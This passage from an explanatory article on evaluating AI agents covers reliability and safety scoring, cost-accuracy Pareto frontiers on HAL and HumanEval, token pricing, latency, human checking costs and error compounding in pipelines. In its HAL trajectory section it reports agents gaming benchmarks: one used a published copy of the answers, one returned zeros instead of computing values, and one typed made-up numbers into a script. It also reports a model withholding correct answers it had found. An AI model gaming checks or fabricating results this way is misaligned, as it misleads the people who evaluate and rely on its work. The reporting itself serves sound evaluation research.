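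The Brier score combines the two qualities. A would get 1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.84, and B would get 1. The score depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. For example, an agent that always claims to be 100% sure gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Accuracy therefore also affects their overall reliability score, which is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, because they use the Brier score alone to represent predictability.

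### When minor and grave violations cancel out

Safety has a score of its own:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those runs)

A model judge reads each trajectory and scores each violation 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. If a trajectory contains several violations, only the most severe counts.

Agents A and B get the same score, although only B cancels strangers' bookings. A commits minor violations, weighted 0.25, in 2% of runs, so it scores 1 − 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.995. B commits grave violations, weighted 1, in 0.5% of runs, so it scores 1 − 0.005 × 1 = 0.995.

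A and B tie because the weights make one grave violation equal to four minor ones. An airline might well think that cancelling a stranger's flight is a hundred times worse than changing a seat without confirmation. With a weight of 0.01 for the minor violation, A would score 0.9998 and B would stay at 0.995. The two component metrics do separate the agents. B scores better on compliance (0.995 against 0.98), but A scores better on harm (0.75 against 0, the worst possible score).

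Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average because the violations that matter most are rare. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still have a high average. They would treat any drop in safety as a breach of a hard limit, which good consistency cannot offset. This is sensible, but it does not break the tie between A and B, because the safety score is already an average over runs.

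Short tests can also miss rare violations. The study's protocol calls for five runs at each of 26 airline tasks, or 130 runs, and B would complete all of them without a violation 52% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent's violation rate is below 0.5%, the airline would need about 600 runs with no violations. Published harm scores can also rest on little data. On the dashboard page *Benchmark: GAIA*, which covers general-assistant tasks, all 15 agents have a harm score of exactly 0.50 or 1.00 and a compliance score of at least 0.98, so each harm score probably reflects a handful of violations at most.

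### Testing 15 models

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They dropped the other 24 airline tasks because their grading or instructions contained errors.

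Under the protocol, the agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o rewrote each task in five ways, imitating hurried users with typos and abbreviations ("population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"). For the fault test, the software made tool calls time out or return errors. For the environment test, it renamed fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the trajectories for violations.

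The dashboard's newest entries are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It does not yet cover later models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. The table gives scores on the 26 airline tasks from four of the dashboard's pages: *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Provider: Google*.

| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness | Compliance |
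|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Consistency and robustness scores can be misleading without the accuracy next to them. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, consistently fails most tasks. Rewording the instructions doesn't lower its accuracy, but its accuracy was already too low to fall much.

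GPT-5.5 came out about four months after GPT-5.2. Accuracy rose by 19 points and calibration improved considerably, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.03 and compliance fell slightly. The gain in consistency is equivalent to one fewer task with mixed results. The accuracies in the table are all multiples of 1/78, which is consistent with three runs of each of the 26 tasks but not with five. With three runs, a task scores 1 if all three have the same outcome and 1/9 otherwise. GPT-5.5's score of 0.829 therefore corresponds to five tasks with mixed results, and GPT-5.2's 0.795 to six.

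**Consistency.** Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low for all models. On the airline tasks, the recent models are much closer to B than to A, but five of the 26 tasks, nearly a fifth, still had mixed results. Consistency is lower on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 scores 0.60 for outcome consistency, according to the GAIA page and *Agent: GPT-5.5*. Across models, repeated runs used similar types of action but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

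**Robustness.** Most models did nearly as well with injected faults or changed formats, but rewording the instructions hurt some of them badly. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69% of its accuracy when the questions were phrased casually. The researchers find it odd that agents handle technical failures better than rewording, but the fault test may have been gentle. In their pseudocode, a fault occurs on 20% of calls, but the test software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. If the real code worked that way, the agent saw an error on only about 2% of its calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

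**Predictability.** Newer models are better calibrated, and the researchers single out Anthropic's Claude models for this. Discrimination, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, has not improved in the same way. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 to 0.79, so the newer model's confidence is closer to its overall success rate, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence did not help in deciding which runs to discard. The study reports a modest ability to do this only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, though GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 suggests that it has some as well. This is a practical problem for the airline, which needs good discrimination to decide which chats to hand to staff.

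**Safety.** The most recent models break the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and most violations are of low or moderate severity. The most common violations are wrong charges and refunds.

The study found that reliability has improved only a little over two years while accuracy has climbed. The raw numbers exaggerate this contrast because even the worst agent has an overall reliability of 0.69, which leaves less room to improve. It is fairer to compare how much of the distance to a perfect score each measure has closed. Between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked agents on the dashboard, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 74.6%, closing 70% of the distance, and overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87, closing 58%. Most of the reliability gain comes from predictability, which rises from 0.43 to 0.84 but is measured by the Brier score and so partly tracks accuracy. Reliability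 does lag behind accuracy, but mainly in consistency, which rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and closes only 36% of the distance.

### Does reliability need its own measures?

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent and could safely claim certainty every time, but they deny that reliability follows from greater capability when accuracy is less than perfect. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with 80% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The range narrows to between 0.81 and 1 at 95% accuracy, and to between 0.96 and 1 at 99%. Measuring consistency separately eventually becomes pointless as accuracy approaches 100%, but today's agents are nowhere near that point on the study's benchmarks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Severity needs separate measurement even at high accuracy, because an agent that fails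 once in a hundred runs can still do grave harm in that one run, and accuracy doesn't measure the chance of that.

Another objection to rewarding consistency is that people sometimes want variety. A brainstorming agent that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be useless. Variety can also raise the success rate. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments with the simpler of the two scaffolds, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at temperature zero. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight the dimensions that conflict with their purpose. They also concede that testing at temperature zero may overstate how reliable agents are at the settings that make them most accurate.

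An AI system can be less reliable when a person reviews its output before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews every suggestion from a coding assistant can tolerate unpredictable failures 10% of the time, but an airline cannot if its agent cancels bookings without human review. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy.

It is harder to answer the objection that the evidence is narrow. The study uses two benchmarks and a single scaffold for each, and the scaffold comparisons on coding tasks showed that another scaffold can change the results. The researchers plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex next. The study also uses only 26 airline tasks. If they are treated as a sample of airline requests in general, an accuracy of 80% has an uncertainty of up to 15 points either way, and repeating the same tasks does little to reduce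 it for an agent that mostly gets the same results each time. A model's ranking can also differ between the two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 ranks second of the 15 agents in overall reliability on the airline tasks, at 0.89, but eighth on GAIA, at 0.79.

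## Cost, and comparing systems on two measures at once

If agents A and B have the same accuracy but B costs four times as much per run, an evaluation that reports only accuracy will rate them equally. Leaving out cost also makes accuracy harder to interpret, because a developer can often raise it just by running the same model more times. Readers can't tell from the score alone whether it reflects a better design or more attempts.

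Suppose A wrote programs instead of handling airline chats, and tests caught every failed attempt. If the developer allowed up to four attempts per task, A's success rate would rise by about 20 points to its pass@4, 99.8%, with the same model, prompts and tools. Its average cost per task would rise from $0.10 to $0.10 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³) = $0.125. B's success rate would stay the same, but its average cost would rise from $0.40 to $0.64 because it would make four attempts at each task it cannot do.

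### The baselines that nobody had tried

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Agents That Matter* that this was a real problem on the popular leaderboard for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. By early 2024, several of the top entries were elaborate agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Among them, LDB runs the program it has written and debugs it if a test fails. LATS explores several alternative versions of the program. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

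The researchers compared these agents with three much simpler ones:

- Retry asks GPT-4 the same question up to five times, at temperature zero.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.5 along the way, so that later attempts differ more.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves through three more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4.

Each of the three stops as soon as a program passes the example tests supplied with the problem. Separate tests then determine whether the program is correct. The table gives averages over five runs of the whole benchmark.

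| Agent | Accuracy | Cost for 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4, debugging with GPT-3.5) | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |

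Warming was as accurate as the best of the elaborate agents. Reflexion cost 1.6 times as much as warming, LDB with GPT-4 cost 2.6 times as much, and LATS cost 55 times as much. Reflexion and LATS did no better than a single attempt by GPT-4. Only one elaborate GPT-4 agent cost less than warming, the version of LDB that debugged with GPT-3.5, and it was about two points less accurate. Results were similar with older versions of the OpenAI models, on which LATS cost $360.

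Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper comparing a new agent with any of these three baselines on HumanEval. Many people had therefore credited planning, reflection and debugging with gains that plain repetition could also produce. HumanEval's problems are easy, and the researchers left open whether these techniques help on harder ones.

Researchers have to compare designs at similar cost to learn which is better, even if they expect prices to fall and only want to find out what is possible. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a programming system whose accuracy rose from almost nothing to over 15% with a thousand attempts per problem and over 30% with a million. If there is no limit on attempts, the highest score may simply go to whoever spends the most.

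### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

With two measures there may be no single best system, but some systems are clearly worse than others. System a dominates system b if

quality(a) ≥ quality(b) and cost(a) ≤ cost(b)

and at least one of the two is a strict inequality. The Pareto frontier consists of the systems that no other system dominates. A buyer who cares only about these two measures can ignore the rest, but still has to decide how much extra quality is worth paying for.

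| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.05 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| pass^4 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

On accuracy and cost, A dominates B because it is equally accurate at a quarter of the price. C is cheaper than A but less accurate, so the frontier consists of A and C. The result changes if the airline measures quality by pass^4, the chance that all four runs of a task succeed. C then scores higher than A and is still cheaper, so it dominates A. B has the highest pass^4 of the three, so the frontier now consists of B and C.

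The agents and their prices are the same in both comparisons, so a frontier depends on the chosen measure of quality. Plotting that measure against cost doesn't justify choosing it. An airline that looked only at accuracy and cost would reject B, which is the best agent for a job that must succeed every time.

Kapoor and colleagues also apply a stricter rule, dropping any agent that falls below the straight line joining two others on a chart of accuracy against cost. A developer can achieve any average on that line by sending a random share of the tasks to each of the two agents. The rule makes the frontier convex, meaning that it never dips below a line between two of its points. No other agent in the HumanEval table dominates a single attempt by GPT-4, but the rule still excludes it, because a developer who sent 76% of the problems to warming and 24% to escalation would pay the same $1.93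 and get 91.2% right instead of 89.6%.

This argument works for accuracy because accuracy is an average over runs, but it can fail for pass^4. Suppose B solves every task that C solves and ten more, and the airline chooses between them by coin toss before each run. On those ten tasks, all four runs succeed only if the coin picks B four times, which has a probability of 1/16. The mixture's pass^4 is 0.70 + 0.10/16 = 0.706, well below the 0.75 halfway between the two agents.

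Random variation can also wrongly place an agent on or off the frontier. In a single pass through the 100 tasks, A has a 44% chance of scoring below B's constant 80, which would make B appear to belong on the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues guard against this by repeating their runs and removing an agent only if another is significantly better.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

In October 2025, a larger team that included the same researchers introduced the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which reports the cost of every entry. Kapoor and colleagues tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. Using hundreds of virtual machines at once cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

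Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found two errors in HAL's results, and HAL's maintainers confirmed both. HAL had counted some model calls twice, more for some entries than others. Its general-purpose scaffold had also looked much worse than a specialised one on the airline tasks because many of the general-purpose runs never reached the grader. The double counting makes small cost differences on HAL unreliable, but it cannot explain a gap much larger than a factor of two.

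Many of the gaps are far larger than that. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web searches, OpenAI's o3 scored 38.8% for $15.15, while Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort scored 13.8% for $779.72. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues call the frontiers steep because the highest accuracy usually came at well below the highest cost. The frontiers were also sparse, containing fewer than a third of the models on average.

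Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven benchmarks, more than any other model, while GPT-5 and the low-effort version of o4-mini were each on it for four. This doesn't make Gemini the best choice. On GAIA, it was on the frontier because of its low cost. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly for $7.80, which is too few for a buyer who needs most answers to be right. The most accurate agent answered 64.8% correctly, for $665.89.

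**Reasoning effort.** Many models have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. In 21 of 36 comparisons in HAL, a higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract says that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the 21 include ties. Most of HAL's results also come from single runs, and if effort made no difference, about half of the comparisons would go each way. It is safer to conclude that more reasoning brought no consistent gain. The "high" setting was also modest for the Claude models, at 4,096 tokens.

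A model doesn't always use more reasoning tokens at a higher reasoning effort setting. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), which tests single model calls and not agents, one model used an average of 716 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 417 at high effort.

**Scaffolds.** The paper's main example of how a scaffold affects cost compares two agents that reached nearly the same accuracy on a web-browsing benchmark for $171 and $1,577, but the agents also use different models. GAIA allows a fairer comparison using the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% for $131 in HAL's general-purpose scaffold and 37.0% for $415 in a specialised research scaffold. Even if HAL had double-counted every call in the $415 figure, the general-purpose scaffold would still be both cheaper and more accurate. With Claude Opus 4, the research scaffold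 was more accurate, at 57.6% against 30.3%, but cost six times as much.

On two other benchmarks, specialised scaffolds were usually more accurate than the general-purpose scaffold. They beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents have to reproduce the results of published papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons, so a buyer would often have to choose between lower cost and higher accuracy.

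Kapoor and colleagues now list 26,597 runs on HAL's website, but they have stopped adding new models to concentrate on reliability, so the leaderboard is mostly a record of 2025. A frontier can go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.1 reached a frontier only on CORE-Bench Hard, where it scored 51.1% for $412. Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code later scored 77.8% for $87. Manual grading raised that score to 95.5%, and the team declared the benchmark solved.

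### What HAL's trajectories revealed

HAL's team also looked at how agents had earned their scores. They used Docent to analyse 2,184 trajectories from four of the benchmarks. Docent uses a language model to search trajectories for behaviour that the evaluator describes.

Some agents took shortcuts. In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent came across the answer to its task online, for instance in a published copy of the benchmark, though it didn't always use that answer. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, an agent returned a grid of zeros instead of calculating the values. On CORE-Bench, one agent couldn't get a script to run and typed made-up numbers into it. A guess costs very little, so a lucky guess looks like an unusually efficient success on a cost chart.

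Other failures had little to do with the agent's ability. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three of the benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. AssistantBench's instructions were not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed them so literally that it withheld correct answers it had found.

In one airline trajectory, the customer had a budget of $1,000, and the agent charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method. In another, the agent booked a return flight from the wrong city. The airline runs used a scaffold from the official τ-bench code that gave the model worked examples. Using Docent, the team found that these examples included test tasks, and it discarded all of the scaffold's scores, which had cost about $1,000 to produce.

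Agents that checked their own results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Checking may not have caused the success, since an agent may find it easier to check its work on an easy task. People reviewed samples of Docent's flags and agreed with 87% to 100% of them. They did not look for behaviour that Docent had missed, so the true number of shortcuts may be higher.

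### Dividing accuracy by cost

A frontier can leave several systems in contention, and it is tempting to combine the two measures into a ratio. Mehta (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, offers two ratios as part of CLEAR, a framework for companies that covers cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability. Latency is how long the user waits, efficacy is the quality of the work, and assurance covers security and obedience to policy. The two cost ratios are

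cost-normalised accuracy = accuracy / cost per task in dollars × 100

cost per success = total cost / number of successful tasks

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-normalised accuracy | 800 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Cost per success | $0.125 | $0.50 | $0.071 |

C does best on both measures, but they always rank systems in the same order because cost per success is 100 divided by cost-normalised accuracy.

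Cost per solved task is useful for comparing systems that succeed about equally often. In Liu and Han's coding tests, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in another scaffold, OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, so OpenCode is the better choice for that model unless there is a good reason to use Claude Code.

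When success rates differ widely, a bad agent can score well on the ratio if it is cheap enough. An agent D that succeeds 10% of the time and costs a tenth of a cent per run would have a cost-normalised accuracy of 0.10 / 0.001 × 100 = 10,000, seven times C's, and each success would cost one cent. But D would fail nine customers out of ten. The formula includes what the airline spends on a failed run but not any losses the failure causes afterwards, to the airline or anyone else.

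Mehta tested six agents on 300 office tasks. The most accurate, Reflexion, scored 74.1% at $5.12 per task, while a smaller model trained for this kind of work scored 70.3% at $0.27. The paper wrongly labels ReAct-GPT-o3 as Pareto-optimal, although the smaller model beat it on every measure in the results. It also labels Reflexion as dominated, which is impossible for the most accurate agent.

Mehta also asked 15 people who manage AI projects in companies to judge whether the agents were ready for use. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 with the full CLEAR score and at 0.41 with efficacy alone. These ratings are opinions, and the study did not follow any of the agents into real use, although Mehta describes the result in the abstract as predicting success in production. The correlations do suggest that experienced buyers care about more than accuracy.

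### Dollars, tokens and changing prices

Providers charge by the token, so an evaluator can work out what an agent costs from its token counts. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models build agents, uses this formula:

cost = [p_in × (N_in − N_cached) + p_cached × N_cached + p_out × N_out] / 1,000,000

Here N_in is the total number of input tokens, N_cached is the number of those tokens that the provider had already processed and stored, and N_out is the number of output tokens. Each p is the price of a million tokens of that kind. The benchmark's developers calculate costs this way because the dollar amounts in their logs did not include some model calls.

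The middle term matters a great deal for agents because an agent usually sends the whole history of its work back to the model at every step, so most of its input is text that the provider has already processed and bills at a discount. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), cached text made up 80% to 99% of the input for every system tested. The cheapest system used 2.6 times as many input tokens as OpenAI's Astra at medium effort but cost about 2% as much.

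Measuring cost in tokens can therefore produce a different frontier from measuring it in dollars. In HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens for three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars for only one. The dollar frontier can also change without anyone rerunning a test, because prices change quickly. When HAL's team wrote their paper, the price of o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

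Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that the right unit for measuring cost depends on who will use the result. Researchers comparing methods may prefer a stable measure, such as the amount of computation. A buyer pays in dollars and can be misled by a substitute for price. For example, Mistral advertised its models by plotting performance against the number of active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses to process each token. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral. Kapoor and colleagues recommended publishing token counts alongside dollar costs so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

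The way a test presents its tasks can also distort cost measurements. In NovelQA, a model receives an entire novel and all the questions about it together, so it processes the book only once, whereas real readers ask one question at a time. Kapoor and colleagues compared giving a model the whole novel with retrieving only the relevant passages. Retrieval was about as accurate and cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when questions were asked one at a time.

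Liu and Han traced the cost differences between scaffolds to three sources: the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step, the amount of history kept, and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, OpenCode sends 7,000, and the minimal mini-SWE-agent sends 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104 and used the most tokens of any scaffold. The gap between the cheapest and most expensive scaffold ranged from under 10% with one model to a factor of three or four with another, so developers have to measure cost for the exact combination of model and scaffold they plan to use.

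### Waiting time and human time

Users also have to wait for an agent to finish. Mehta measures the share of tasks that finish within a limit, such as 3 seconds for customer support and 30 seconds for writing code. For a chat, this is more suitable than the average wait, because a few very long waits can annoy customers without changing the average much. HAL doesn't report latency because running hundreds of tests at once causes delays that an ordinary user would not see.

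A system that uses few tokens or costs little may still be slow. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 555 tasks involving companies' customer records. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest success rate, 83.6%, and used the fewest tokens, so it was alone on the frontier for those two measures. Two other models succeeded less often but responded faster, in about 6 and 7 seconds on average, so they were on the frontier for success rate and latency. The most expensive system, Claude Opus 5, cost 89 times as much as the cheapest and came second in accuracy.

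People also spend time supervising. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent rereads a file three times or takes a turn without doing anything, the person watching has to wait and then check that nothing went wrong. The study found that tokens per solved task differed 40-fold between scaffolds, which it treats as a 40-fold difference in spending, all else being equal. However, much of the extra text may be cached and cheap, though a person would still take just as long to read it.

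Labour can easily cost more than the model. Suppose the airline spends $5 of staff time fixing each request an agent gets wrong. If p is the success rate, the full cost per request is the cost of a run plus (1 − p) × $5. The first row of the table assumes the airline learns of every failure at no cost. In the second row, staff spend $0.50 worth of time checking each of A's chats, because nobody can predict which will fail. B and C always fail on the same kinds of request, so the airline sends those straight to its staff and doesn't check the rest. Neither row includes the cost of policy violations.

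| Full cost per request | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures found for free | $1.10 | $1.40 | $1.55 |
| Checking included | $1.60 | $1.32 | $1.54 |

C looked best on cost per success but is the most expensive of the three in the first row. The very cheap agent D would cost $4.50. In the second row, B is the cheapest, although A dominated it on accuracy and the price of a run. B is cheaper than A once checking a chat costs more than $0.22, the wage for about 26 seconds of work at $30 an hour. The airline can save this money only if it has learned which requests B can't handle and real requests resemble the ones it tested.

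Human time can also improve the result. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which simple feedback from a person raised GPT-4's success on a set of difficult programming problems from 0% to over 86%. Testing the model without any help would make it look useless, but allowing help without recording the time spent would overstate its ability.

### Improving quality and cost together

Developers who measure cost can also try to reduce it. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the prompts and examples for a question-answering system, looking for settings that kept accuracy high and prompts short. The cost of running the system fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama 3 70B, at similar accuracy. They estimated that these savings would cover the one-off cost of the search after 1,350 questions.

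*ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole scaffolds. The software repeatedly edits an agent's prompts, tools and control code, then runs the old and new versions several times on the same tasks. It keeps an edit if there is good evidence that the edit improved quality or cost without making the other much worse. The developer chooses the balance between quality and cost only at the end.

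They delay that choice because some runs are cheap only because the agent gives up early. An edit that prevents this raises both quality and cost, so a strict cost limit would reject it. If the software keeps the edit, later edits can remove the waste. The runs need repeating because cost varies a lot by chance. When Qian and colleagues ran the same agent six times on each of 20 tasks, the standard deviation of a task's cost averaged about a quarter of its mean.

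On new tasks from the benchmark ClawMark, the method raised quality from 70.9% to 81.4% and cut the cost per task from $1.17 to $1.01. On GAIA2, quality rose from 56.2% to 62.9% and cost fell from $0.78 to $0.45. In both cases the new scaffold dominates the old one with the same underlying model. It was also cheaper than scaffolds the researchers had optimised for quality alone, and its quality was higher by 7.5 points on ClawMark and 5.6 on GAIA2. These figures exclude the cost of the search, so whether the method saves money overall depends on how many tasks the finished agent handles.

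## Measuring the parts and measuring the whole

To improve a system, or to make it cheaper without making it worse, a developer has to know which part to change. The developer can't tell this from the whole system's success rate. Scores for the separate parts can help, but improving one part can make the whole system worse, and some failures don't come from any single part.

### Scoring a pipeline stage by stage

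The problem is easiest to see in a compound system with a fixed sequence of steps. Suppose the airline runs a help desk that answers passengers' questions from its manual. A retriever picks some passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer. Developers commonly measure four things:

- Retrieval recall: the share of the relevant passages that the retriever found.
- Retrieval precision: the share of the retrieved passages that are relevant.
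- Faithfulness, or groundedness: the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved passages support.
- Answer correctness: whether the answer agrees with one that an expert has written.

If the manual has four relevant passages and the retriever returns ten, including three of those four, recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/10. Returning more passages never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision.

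An answer can be faithful to the retrieved passage and still be wrong. If the retriever returns last year's baggage allowance, a faithful answer repeats it. If the model instead gives the current allowance from its training data, the answer is correct but unfaithful. The end-to-end measure for the help desk is correctness on a sample of real questions, regardless of what the retriever returned.

Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes a larger system for a corporate client, in which a router first decides which specialised agents should handle a question. The engineers scored retrieval only on questions that had reached the right agents, so that routing mistakes would not lower the retriever's score. They raised routing accuracy from the 70s to the high 80s by working on the most damaging kinds of error.

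If the retriever is scored only on correctly routed questions, improving the router can lower the retriever's score. Suppose a router sends 70 of 100 questions to the right agent, and the retriever finds the right document for 63 of those, or 90%. A better router sends 88 to the right agent, but the 18 extra questions are harder, and the retriever succeeds on only 9 of them. The retrieval score falls to 72/88, or 82%, even though the retriever hasn't changed and the number of questions that pass both stages has risen from 63 to 72.

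### A better part in a worse system

For a pipeline with one retriever and one model, the end-to-end accuracy is

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

where r is the share of questions for which the retriever finds the right document, a is the share of answers that are correct with that document, and b is the share that are correct without it. If r is 90%, a is 80% and b is 10%, the help desk answers 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of questions correctly.

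Now suppose the developers make the retriever return more passages, which raises r to 95%. The model has to read longer, noisier text, so a falls to 74%. The help desk's accuracy becomes 0.95 × 0.74 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 70.8%, about 2 points lower than before, even though retrieval improved by 5 points.

These numbers are invented, and the extra text may not hurt some models. But a small drop in *a* is enough to cancel the gain. If *a* had stayed the same, better retrieval would have added 3.5 points, but that gain disappears once *a* drops below 76.3%.

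Gains can also fail to add up when they overlap. If the help desk gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and each of two checking programs catches 10 of those errors, the two together could catch anywhere from 10 to 20, depending on how many they both catch. Testing the programs separately doesn't show how large that overlap is.

In *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025) define the goal of tuning a compound AI system as the highest average score for the whole system. Their survey covers 26 automatic tuning methods. One, TextGrad, uses a language model to criticise the final output, then works backwards, suggesting a change to each component's prompt. The researchers warn that imprecise criticism can cause errors to accumulate. Like a human developer, such a method has to identify which component caused a bad result.

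### Errors over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps where the help desk takes two. If a task needs N correct steps, and each is correct with probability p regardless of the others, then

probability that all steps are correct = pᴺ

| Accuracy per step | Success over 20 steps | Length at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 90% | 139 steps |

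Errors compound over the steps of a task, which makes long tasks harder for agents, but *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that it also makes small improvements valuable. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% hardly shows on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task that an agent can finish with a 50% success rate.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one, but neither is true of real agents. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong ID or a missing filter gets into a table or a plan, which the agent then uses as if it were correct. Every later step can be consistent with the mistake and still be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which putting wrong outputs into a model's history lowered its accuracy on later steps.

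Dependence can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half its tasks and has an independent 90% chance of getting each step right on the other half. Its average step accuracy is 95%, so the formula predicts that it will complete 36% of 20-step tasks. It actually completes (1 + 0.9²⁰) / 2 = 56%, because its errors are concentrated in half the tasks.

Recovery matters even more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed beyond repair. The calculation is simple if we leave out permanent failure. Suppose that at each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 5% and a contaminated run returns to clean with probability c.

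| Chance of repair per step (c) | Runs that are clean after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 91% |

Agents seem to repair their errors more often when they get an error message. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after much trial and error. They did worse at long, multi-step tasks in which nothing prompted them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an analysis of 2,518 trajectories in which agents rarely caught their own errors. HAL found that agents succeed more often when they check their results, which is consistent with this pattern, though checking may not be the cause.

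*The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that independent compounding is a useful null model but not a confirmed law, and that long runs tend either to go fine or to derail badly. Developers still have to test complete runs at realistic lengths. They can compare the measured success rate with pᴺ, the rate that independent compounding predicts. A much higher rate suggests recovery or concentrated errors, and a much lower one suggests that errors are spreading.

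### Changing one part at a time

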